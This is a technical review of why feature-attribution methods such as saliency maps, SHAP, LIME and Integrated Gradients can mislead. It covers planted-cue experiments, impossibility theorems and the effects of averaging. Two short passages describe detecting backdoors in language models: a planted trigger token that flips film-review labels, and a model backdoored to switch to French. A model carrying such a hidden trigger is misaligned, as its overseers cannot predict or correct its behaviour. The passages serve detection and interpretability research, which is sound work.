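In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes to the images that would move the saliency map while keeping the network and its predicted label the same. No pixel changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the changes were hard to see. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above it.

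Random changes also disturbed the maps. When every pixel's value rose or fell by 8 at random, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods tested. Deliberate changes disturbed the maps far more. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues say explicitly that the maps were not wrong. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and the sensitivity differs because the slope of a deep network can change a great deal over a tiny distance. This is a problem in practice because a doctor who sees a highlighted region will probably assume it also matters in a nearly identical scan.

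If the network causes misleading attributions, changing it should help. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that objects are easier to recognise in the saliency maps of networks that better resist small hostile changes to their inputs. This is better evidence that the maps are readable than that they are faithful. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness with ROAD, the deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their surroundings. They removed up to 70% of a small image network's weights, retraining as they went, and accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. The plain gradient scored best with 20% of the weights removed, and Integrated Gradients with 50 to 70% removed. These differences may partly reflect how well each pruned network handles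 missing pixels. Still, a method's score on one network is a poor guide to its score on another, even when both are equally accurate.

### Planted cues in images

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on cues unrelated to the task. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class only. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class. For comparison, they used normal networks for which that figure was below 10%.

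They then compared each saliency map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, measured with SSIM, for networks that rely on the tag and for normal networks that ignore it. SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hand, relies on tag | Hand, ignores tag | Knee, relies on tag | Knee, ignores tag | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, ignores tag |
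|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag both in networks that rely on it and in networks that ignore it. The difference in highlighting between the two nearly disappears on the dog photographs, and for the plain gradient it is reversed. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. No method reliably indicated that the network relied on the blurred background.

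Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no usable warning to an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. The maps of the two kinds of network did differ (for three of the four methods their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42), but an engineer with one network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some methods may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation detect such cues.

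Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. Telling the second group to watch for such cues did not change their median. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the defective classifier.

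### Planted words in text

Attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same text. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film-review sentence in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two others give it the lowest and a fourth gives it a middling one.

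Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data to test which attribution methods to trust. They invented new tokens, inserted them into extra training examples and made them determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "negative" and another "positive". In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. Models trained on this data got nearly 100% accuracy on test examples with the shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The first group must therefore have used the planted tokens.

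They then measured precision, the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted. They checked only the top token when one had been planted, and the top two when a pair had been. The table shows some of the results for film-review sentences. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
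|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, vector mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The most striking difference is between the top two rows, which use the same gradients but reduce each token's gradient vector to one number in different ways. Taking the vector's length works almost perfectly on BERT. Taking the mean lets positive and negative entries cancel, and precision falls to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used the mean, reported an accuracy of only 12 to 13% at finding single-token shortcuts. However, the length is never negative, so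 it shows how important a token is but not which way it pushes the prediction.

No setting was best in every case. The length of the gradient was best for BERT but found only about half of the tokens in a pair for the LSTM, while gradient times input did the reverse. A perfect score on single tokens also didn't guarantee a good score on pairs. On long film reviews, the score for gradient times input on the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token to take effect. Each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but most of the gaps are large. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked mostly simpler models on 32 datasets and found that explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset and did not always track model accuracy.

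Attributions have also found cues that the analyst did not specify in advance. One example is a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in the training data to control a model's output. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines gradients with attention, the weights a transformer uses to mix information between tokens, and looks for tokens with abnormally high scores. In one sentence from a film review, the meaningless trigger "tq" clearly stood out from the other words. Averaging over all the poisoned sentences picked out the same kind of token, which confirmed that the trigger mattered in general, but a single sentence was enough to find it.

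*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attributions less directly, to help choose which words to edit in metamorphic tests. These tests edit an input in a way that should change the output predictably or not at all, then check whether the model behaves as expected. The errors revealed models that relied too heavily on named entities and topical keywords. This is a sensible use of an unreliable score because the evidence comes from the model's response to the edit, and a wrong attribution only wastes a test.

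In the successful cases, the cue is a token, so one input feature can carry it, and it is present in the input being examined. It also has a strong effect, often enough to determine the output by itself, which is rarely true of shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data. Where Bastings and colleagues got precision near 1, they could identify the right settings only because they already knew what the cue was.

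### Deleting tokens from prompts

Tests on recent language models mostly use deletion. They typically hold the model's response fixed, remove the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and track how quickly the response's probability falls. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, sorts the tokens into at most 20 groups by score and removes one group at a time, because removing tokens individually would require a model run for each. The test ranks tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so it cannot detect scores with the wrong sign.

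One failure specific to language models arises from the text they write before answering. A fact in the prompt may affect the answer through an intermediate step, and an attribution that goes straight from the answer to the prompt misses this route. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead passes the scores back through the generated steps. On two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this beat the direct version in all 40 comparisons, which covered five attribution methods, two datasets and two measures. The average improvement was 11% and the largest was 30%. The explanation still covers a single response, so a better account of the computation reduced this error without pooling across inputs.

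Other rankings are harder to trust because of how researchers evaluate them. Two common measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, randomly delete tokens with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each score is the probability of keeping the token. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2.4 tokens on average and the second 0.6. The model will probably reproduce its response better from the longer text, whether or not the scores are more faithful. The paper's corrected measures adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

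This matters for published claims. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives to the gradient to account for changing slopes, and reports the most faithful token scores of the methods it compares. Its main results use Soft-NC and Soft-NS. It supports them with deletion curves, which avoid the problem because they depend only on the ranking. However, it says a larger area under the curve is better when the most important tokens are deleted first, whereas *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* treats a smaller area as better. A smaller area is better, because deleting tokens in the order of a faithful ranking should make the probability fall quickly. The discrepancy may be only a slip in wording, but it makes the results hard to compare. Small samples add to the difficulty. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*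 (2026), for example, tests six models on only seven prompts.

### High scores without effects

Scores for units inside a model can mislead in the same way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a language model can detect that researchers have altered its activations. It breaks the model's computation into latents using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a layer computes instead of its activations. It scores each latent by how strongly it pushes directly towards the answer "Yes". Removing the 200 latents with the highest scores did not measurably change how often the model detected the alteration. Removing fewer than 200 latents with negative scores cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The direct score omits a latent's effects through later layers, which here were larger than the direct effects and had the opposite sign.

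*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model with a backdoor that makes it switch to French. In late layers, a latent can get a high gradient score because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. The study therefore treats gradient scores as supporting evidence and also relies on interventions. Attributing an output to internal units instead of pixels or tokens does not by itself make the attribution faithful.

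### Errors of the method, errors of the test and true limits

Many of these failures are errors of the method, and a better calculation for the same input reduces or removes them. Examples are a baseline that stays fixed when the data shifts, a mean in which the gradient's entries cancel out, and a score that ignores the steps between prompt and answer. Madsen and colleagues object that nothing guarantees such a calculation will work on an ordinarily trained model. The results for BERT and the LSTM support this objection, but they also show that a per-input method can work very well on a particular model.

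Errors that come from the test disappear when the researcher measures something else. Examples are the randomisation test's bias towards noisy maps and the advantage that Soft-NC and Soft-NS give to methods with high average scores. Ghorbani and colleagues' result is another example if it is read as a test of faithfulness, because it penalises the gradient for correctly tracking a change in the network's slope.

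The remaining problems would affect even a perfect attribution. Suppose someone knew the exact effect of every pixel in an X-ray without a hospital tag. They would still need other inputs to learn what the network does when a tag is present. Exact scores could also show that a blurred background matters, but they could not identify the blur itself as the reason, because blur is a relation among many pixels and each score covers only one. Madsen and colleagues add that two equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions for the same input. If the models work differently, both attributions may be right, and neither reveals much about the task that the models were trained on.

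## Why small units and single inputs are hard to explain

The experiments described so far do not show whether a better attribution method would solve the problem. Three theoretical arguments suggest that it would not always be enough. The first is about the size of the explanatory unit. If features act only together, no list of scores for the separate features fully describes their effect. The second is about scope, because scores for one input do not determine what the model does at other inputs, even very similar ones. The third is that Shapley values and LIME assign credit to features that have no influence on the output in question. Much of this third argument concerns the inputs that these methods use for comparison, rather than scope. None of the three arguments gives a reason to prefer internal concepts to input features.

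### Features that act only together

The argument about size goes like this:

1. Faithful scores add up. If someone removes any set of features, the output falls by the sum of their scores.
2. Networks compute some things from several features jointly, so that removing one feature does as much damage as removing all of them.
3. For such a function, scores for single features cannot add up correctly for every set, but scores for groups can.

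You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, supply the mathematics for the last step. They define the deletion error of a set R as the gap between the true drop in output and the predicted one,

deletion error = | f(x) − f(x∖R) − (sum of the scores in R) |

and add it up over every possible set R.

The simplest case is the product of d features, each of which is 0 or 1, at the input where all of them are 1. The output is 1, and removing any non-empty set of features lowers it to 0, so the true drop is always 1. If there are two features with scores s and t, the total error is |1 − s| + |1 − t| + |1 − s − t|. As in the earlier example with x₂·x₃, scores of 1 and 1 fit the drops from removing each feature alone, while scores of ½ and ½ fit the drop from removing both. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no other scores give a lower error.

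With more features, it is enough to consider equal scores, because the features are interchangeable and averaging the scores over all orderings of the features cannot raise the total. If every feature gets the score s, the total error for three features is

3·|1 − s| + 3·|1 − 2s| + |1 − 3s|

which is smallest at s = ½, where it equals 2. For four features, the sum becomes 4·|1 − s| + 6·|1 − 2s| + 4·|1 − 3s| + |1 − 4s|. Its minimum is 5, for any s between ⅓ and ½. The table compares these minima with the totals for some familiar methods, using a baseline of zero.

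| Features | Non-empty sets | Gradient times input (1 each) | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values (1/d each) | Best single-feature scores | One group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The last column puts all the features into one group with a score of 1. Under the paper's definition, a group loses its whole score if any member is missing, so the predicted drop is correctly 1 for every non-empty set of removed features. More generally, You and colleagues prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error.

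The result depends on the test, and the product causes little trouble if someone inserts features into an empty input instead. Scoring every feature zero is then right for every set except the full one, so the total error is at most 1. Insertion becomes difficult when two products share a feature, as in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. The best single-feature scores are 0, 1 and 0, which give a total insertion error of 2, while scoring the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} 1 each gives no error. The paper calls such features "correlated", but the proof is about how the function combines them, not whether their values are correlated in the data.

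### How strong the argument about size is

Requiring scores to add up for every set is demanding. Scores of 1 each give a perfect answer to someone who only wants to know what happens when a single feature is missing. The growth of the total error is also less alarming because the number of sets grows faster. The smallest possible total for the product is 251 with ten features and 184,755 with 20, and You and colleagues conjecture from a fitted curve that it keeps growing exponentially. On that curve, each added feature multiplies the error by about 1.94, but it doubles the number of sets. The average error per set falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.25 with ten and 0.18 with 20.

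The theorem is better read as a limit on explanations than as a limit on accuracy. The paper presents it as a limit on self-attributing networks, which compute their output as a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one feature or group, and concludes that such networks cannot perform well with single features. This follows if the weights are fixed. However, the paper's definition lets the weights depend on the whole input, and a network of that kind can output the right value for every input while its scores still mispredict the effect of removing features. As a limit on explanations, the theorem also covers scores computed for an ordinary network after training, although errors in those scores do not change the network's predictions.

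In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied how much a real network's output depends on features jointly. They explained one input at a time, which holds scope fixed. They masked random parts of a text or image, recorded the model's output for each masked copy, and fitted two kinds of explanation to the results. One was a linear model with a term for each feature. The other also had terms for combinations of features, which they found by first fitting a series of small decision trees. On fresh masked copies from four datasets (film reviews, two question-answering tasks and captioned photographs), the explanations with combinations reproduced the outputs about 15 to 25% more faithfully on average.

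This is good evidence for the claim about size, because the inputs and the vocabulary stay the same. It also shows that single-feature scores can capture a good deal, at least when fitted directly to the masked outputs. In earlier tests that the paper cites, SHAP scores predicted such outputs worse than guessing the average every time, so the choice of single-feature method can matter as much as the choice between features and groups. All of these figures describe the models' behaviour on text and images from which the masks have removed, on average, a random half of the input.

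Group scores do better only if the groups match the function. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of d sensors detects smoke, and all of them do. A single group of all the sensors with a score of 1 predicts that removing any of them silences the alarm, which is true only when all are removed. Giving each sensor a score of zero would be wrong only in that case. Groups can still describe the alarm exactly, but they need one group for each term of the alarm's polynomial, which has 2ᵈ − 1 terms. Two sensors give three terms, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and 20 sensors give over a million.

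Real models seem to need far fewer. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to match the faithfulness of the full fitted explanation on film reviews and captioned images. Important combinations also tended to contain smaller important ones, which makes them easier to find. When they listed the strongest combinations and dropped one feature from each, the remaining combination was also on the list more than 80% of the time. Their method needs only about a tenth as many runs of the model as its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), but at the largest setting it still requires over 16,000 runs for a review of 256 words.

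*Sum-of-Parts* avoids the search by training a network to choose the groups. For each input, one module selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the features. The original network, with its weights frozen, makes a prediction from each group with the rest of the input blanked out. Another module gives each group a weight, many of them zero, and the final output is the weighted sum of the predictions. The paper tests this method on photographs (ImageNet-S), maps of matter in simulated universes (CosmoGrid) and questions about short texts (MultiRC). For comparison, it also has the original network predict from only the top-scoring fifth of the features chosen by each of several attribution methods.

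| | Photographs, error | Maps, mean squared error | Texts, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole input | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| Top fifth by SHAP | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| Top fifth by LIME | 32.7% | 0.049 | 47.5% |
| Top fifth by Integrated Gradients | 58.1% | 0.042 | 48.5% |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of all the explainable models on photographs and maps, and tied for the lowest on texts. Yet its error on photographs and maps was nearly three times the original network's, so the groups leave out much of what that network uses. The comparison is also uneven, because Sum-of-Parts can combine 20 different groups, each covering a fifth of the input, while the other explainable models here get only one fifth. On photographs, using two groups instead of five raised the error by 6 percentage points, but using more than five helped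 little. These results show that several groups work better than one, but they are weaker evidence on whether groups work better than single features, which Butler and colleagues tested more directly.

### Different models with the same scores

People usually use attribution scores to predict how a model would respond to a different input. They want to know, for example, whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances, or whether an X-ray classifier would react to a change in a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for a large class of methods and models, using the scores to answer such questions may be no better than random guessing.

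A small example shows why. Take two models with one feature, an input of x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

- Model A outputs x everywhere.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Each has only one feature, x, so any method whose scores sum to the difference between those outputs must give x a score of 1 in both models. But a slight increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

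The theorem extends this to many features under these assumptions:

- The method has completeness. If the baseline is a whole dataset, as is usual for SHAP, the average output over that dataset takes the place of f(x′).
- The method is linear. If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that the method would give to its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does within some interval around the feature's value, the class contains models that do the same there and continue in straight lines outside. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
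- Some of the baseline inputs lie outside that interval.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the interval, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly answering "falls" for the least favourable falling model, and let specificity be the probability of correctly not giving that answer for the least favourable rising model. Then, for any decision rule that uses only the scores,

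specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, with ½ for each.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues build models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity lets them treat each feature separately, and completeness sets a feature's score to its function's value at x minus that function's average over the baseline. They keep the function fixed inside the interval around x and change the slope of the straight line outside it until the average gives the score they want. Any behaviour near the input is therefore compatible with any score, so a rising model and a falling one can have identical scores. A rule that answers "falls" with probability p for those scores is right with probability p about the falling model and 1 − p about the rising one.

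The theorem also holds for questions about several features at once, so the argument concerns the scope of an explanation rather than the number of features in it.

### Ways around the theorem

Attribution methods don't have to satisfy completeness, and those that don't can avoid this failure. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature, because it measures exactly that. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this task because they also depend on what the model does at distant baseline inputs. That dependence is only part of the problem, since the gradient is also unreliable for larger changes.

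The theorem is a worst-case result, so it guarantees that misleading models exist in the class but not that training produces them. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a simple family, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of these models. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

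The image results deserve some caution because the questions concerned changing a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range. Such a change has a tiny effect, and smaller changes sometimes left the computed output unchanged. Few people use a saliency map to learn the sign of an effect that small.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to state the question precisely and then put it to the model. To find out whether the output responds to one feature within some range, pick n random values in that range, run the model on each, and report a response if the output ever moves. If the output really is constant, this test never raises a false alarm. If it moves by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, the test detects it with probability

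1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For an output change of at least 0.01, a range of 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% probability of detection. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the paper estimates that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The tester must also know a limit on how fast the output can change, which is hard to obtain for a large network.

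Knowing more about the model can also make an explanation informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure how much an explanation narrows down which function the model could be. They start with all the functions in some class that agree with the model's prediction for one input, then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are, as a family, less able to fit random labels. Gradients are uninformative by this standard if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded output. They remain uninformative even if the model must stay close to a straight line, because tiny ripples can give it any slope at a single point. Gradients become informative if both the function's steepness and how fast its slope changes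 are limited. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees of limited depth when the family has to fit enough points.

An explanation can be faithful to the model at one input and still fail this standard. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's SHAP value is exactly its function's output at the given input minus that function's average output. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that this value is uninformative if each function can be an arbitrarily deep tree, because we can infer almost nothing from it about how the model behaves on other inputs.

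They also show that an explanation can become informative if it comes with a guarantee. For functions with limited steepness, a gradient is informative if the developer certifies that gradients change only slowly within a stated distance of the input. Without such a guarantee, outsiders could try to collect many explanations and check them against each other. According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), this can take an extremely large number of queries when there are many features, and the number depends on how local the explanations are. Pooling the scores for many inputs is therefore not an easy substitute for knowing how far each explanation extends.

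### Credit for features that are switched off

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, begin with a requirement that seems hard to dispute. A local attribution should give nothing to a feature that has no influence on the output and is statistically independent of the features that do. They then show that Shapley values violate it even when all the features are independent and the computation is exact. Their example is

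f = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₆ > 0

The feature x₆ acts as a switch. When it is negative, changing x₃ alone does nothing. Still, the Shapley value of x₃ is

½ · P(x₆ > 0) · a₃ · (x₃ − average of x₃)

x₃ receives credit because Shapley values average its contribution over all the orders in which the features can be added. In half of these orders, x₃ is added before the switch, x₆. Since x₆ is not yet fixed at its negative value, the method averages over both positions of the switch, and x₃ affects the output when the switch is positive. In the other half, x₆ is already fixed, so adding x₃ changes nothing.

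This credit can be large enough to rank an inactive feature above an active one. Suppose every coefficient is 1 and every feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0, 0, −0.5), the output is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The inactive feature x₃ gets a Shapley value of ¼ · 0.8 = 0.2, while the active feature x₁ gets ¾ · 0.2 = 0.15.

LIME has a similar weakness because some of its altered copies of the input have the switch in the other position, where the output does depend on x₃ and x₄. Amoukou and Brunel show this by experiment but do not prove it. On a dataset of German loan applicants, they also found that halving the width of LIME's neighbourhood reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

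Whether any of this is an error depends on what "no influence" means. A common axiom, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls sensitivity, requires a score of zero only for features that never affect the model's output. Shapley values satisfy this axiom, but x₃ does affect the output whenever x₆ is positive, so the axiom allows it a nonzero score. Amoukou and Brunel also require a score of zero for any feature that is inactive at the input being explained. Their requirement is right for someone who wants to know what the model used for this prediction. If the question is how this input differs from a typical one, some credit for x₃ is defensible.

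The formula also suggests a simple repair, which is to compare the input only with inputs that have a negative x₆. P(x₆ > 0) is then zero, and so is the score of x₃. The explanation still covers one input, but the method compares it with a smaller set of inputs.

### Scoring regions of similar inputs

Amoukou and Brunel propose a different repair called R-LOCO, short for regional leave out covariates. It divides the data into regions where the model relies on the same features, then gives every input the average scores of its region:

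1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out. The target can be the output of the network that needs explaining.
2. For every input in the dataset, record how much the prediction gets worse without each feature. This gives each input a list of scores.
3. Group the inputs whose lists are similar.
4. Assign a new input to the group whose members are closest to it, and report that group's average scores.

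If all members of a group lie in a region where one linear formula applies, the scores for features that do not mark the region's boundary provably depend only on that formula. If some members lie outside the region, the resulting error grows in proportion to their share.

The table applies the ideal version of each method to the input above. To leave out a feature, we average the output over that feature's values. The score is the squared change in the output.

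| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Leave one out, this input | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Leave one out, region average (R-LOCO) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out, average over all inputs | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |

The second row gives x₃ a score of zero without any averaging, because leaving out one feature at a time keeps the switch in its actual position. Averaging over the region keeps the zeros but loses the fact that x₂ mattered more than x₁ for this input. Averaging over all inputs loses the zeros as well. The theorem's condition doesn't require averaging over several inputs either, since a group that contains only one input always lies within one region.

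Regions may still help in practice, because the models in step 1 are imperfect and averaging reduces the noise in their errors. Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on the function above and on two harder ones, one with squares and square roots and one with products of pairs. They measured the share of each method's top-ranked features that the function used at the input, excluding the switches.

| Method | Linear pieces | Squares and roots | Products of pairs |
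|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, grouping by input values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Leave one out, all inputs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO clearly did best, and the comparison with the true regions shows that most of its errors come from grouping the inputs badly. The 41% figure for Shapley values is surprisingly low. For the function with linear pieces, exact Shapley values are ¾ of the feature's value for active features and ¼ for inactive ones. With values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the active features should fill about 80% of the top two places. The low figure is probably due partly to how the experiment computed or ranked the scores, as well as to the method's own weakness. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, leave-one-out scores for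 single inputs without averaging, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the regions.

R-LOCO can also fail to separate regions where a model behaves differently. One example is a function f that equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, with both features spread evenly around zero. The effect of x₂ is opposite in the two regions, but leaving out either feature gives a squared change of x₂² in both, so R-LOCO cannot separate them. Adding the signed changes to the lists fixes this case. The reported scores are still averages of squared changes, so they show how important a feature is but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

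It is also unclear how well the approach carries over to neural networks. Amoukou and Brunel point out that ReLU networks consist of linear pieces. But their proofs assume regions with sides parallel to the axes, which the pieces of a network generally don't have. A large network may also have so many pieces that hardly any two inputs share one.

Their tests on real data used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on a diabetes dataset and one of Californian house prices. They set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how much the predictions worsened. On the diabetes data, predictions worsened most when R-LOCO chose the features. On the house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and another regional method was slightly better after that. Amoukou and Brunel also grouped inputs by their SHAP values and averaged those values within each group, which changes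 the scope of the scores but not the features. On the diabetes data, the averages did no better than SHAP values for single inputs.

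## What averaging over many inputs does

Averaging brought SHAP no gain on the diabetes data, but whether it helps in general depends on what is wrong with the individual scores. The score that a method gives one feature on input x can be written as

s(x) = t(x) + b + e(x)

Here t(x) is the feature's true effect on that input, b is an error that the method makes on every input, and e(x) is an error that varies from input to input and averages to zero. The pooled score over n inputs is the mean

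S = (1/n) · Σ s(xₖ)

This equals the average true effect, plus b, plus the average of the varying errors.

### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

If the varying errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, their average over n inputs has standard deviation σ/√n. Suppose a feature raises the output by 0.2 on every input, σ is 1 and b is zero. With normally distributed errors, the score for a single input has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging over 100 inputs reduces the standard error to 0.1, and the average score has the wrong sign about 2% of the time. Halving the standard error to 0.05 takes 400 inputs.

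The errors may not be independent, for example if a dataset contains many nearly identical photographs. If the errors on any two inputs have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error with 100 inputs is 0.33 instead of 0.1, and adding more inputs can't reduce it below about 0.32.

Averaging does not reduce b. If b is −0.3 in the example above, the expected score is −0.1. A single score then has the wrong sign 54% of the time, an average over 100 inputs 84% of the time, and an average over 10,000 inputs practically always. Adding more inputs therefore makes the wrong answer look more certain. A badly chosen baseline can cause this kind of error because analysts usually apply the same baseline to the whole dataset.

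Real effects can cancel too, as in the earlier example of the word "lively". SHAP values can cancel even if the feature always works in the same direction, as they may have done for the linear probe on GPT-2's latents. Analysts therefore often average the absolute values:

A = (1/n) · Σ |s(xₖ)|

This keeps opposite effects from cancelling, but the errors no longer cancel either. The table shows the two averages for a very large number of inputs, with σ = 1 and b = 0.

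| True effect | Signed mean | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 on every input | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| None | 0 | 0.80 |
| +3 on half of the inputs, −3 on the rest | 0 | 3.00 |

The signed mean does not distinguish the feature with strong opposite effects from the one with no effect. The mean absolute score identifies the strong feature but barely separates the weak one from the useless one, and more inputs would not help separate them. Both are worth reporting.

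### What a correct average leaves open

A feature's average effect can be computed from its effects on individual inputs, but those effects can't be recovered from the average. A global score of 0.2, averaged over 30 inputs, is correct if the effect is 0.2 on every input, if it is 6 on one and zero on the other 29, or if it is +3 on 16 and −3 on 14.

A global explanation can therefore pass its test where a local one fails simply because it has to get one number right instead of 30. This matters when someone uses the average to explain a single input. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then the standard deviation of the true effects, τ, which is 0, 1.08 and 2.99 in the three cases. If the local scores have a typical error of 1, the average is more accurate for a single input than the local score in the first case, slightly less accurate in the second and much less accurate in the third.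 In general, if the local method has no constant bias, pooling improves the description of individual inputs when τ is smaller than σ and worsens it when τ is larger.

We can't tell from the scores alone how much of their variation comes from differences in the true effects and how much comes from errors. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, the variance of the scores is τ² + σ², where τ² is the variance of the true effects and σ² is the variance of the errors. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as measured effects for a sample of inputs. Splitting the inputs into groups with similar effects, as R-LOCO tries to do, reduces τ within each group.

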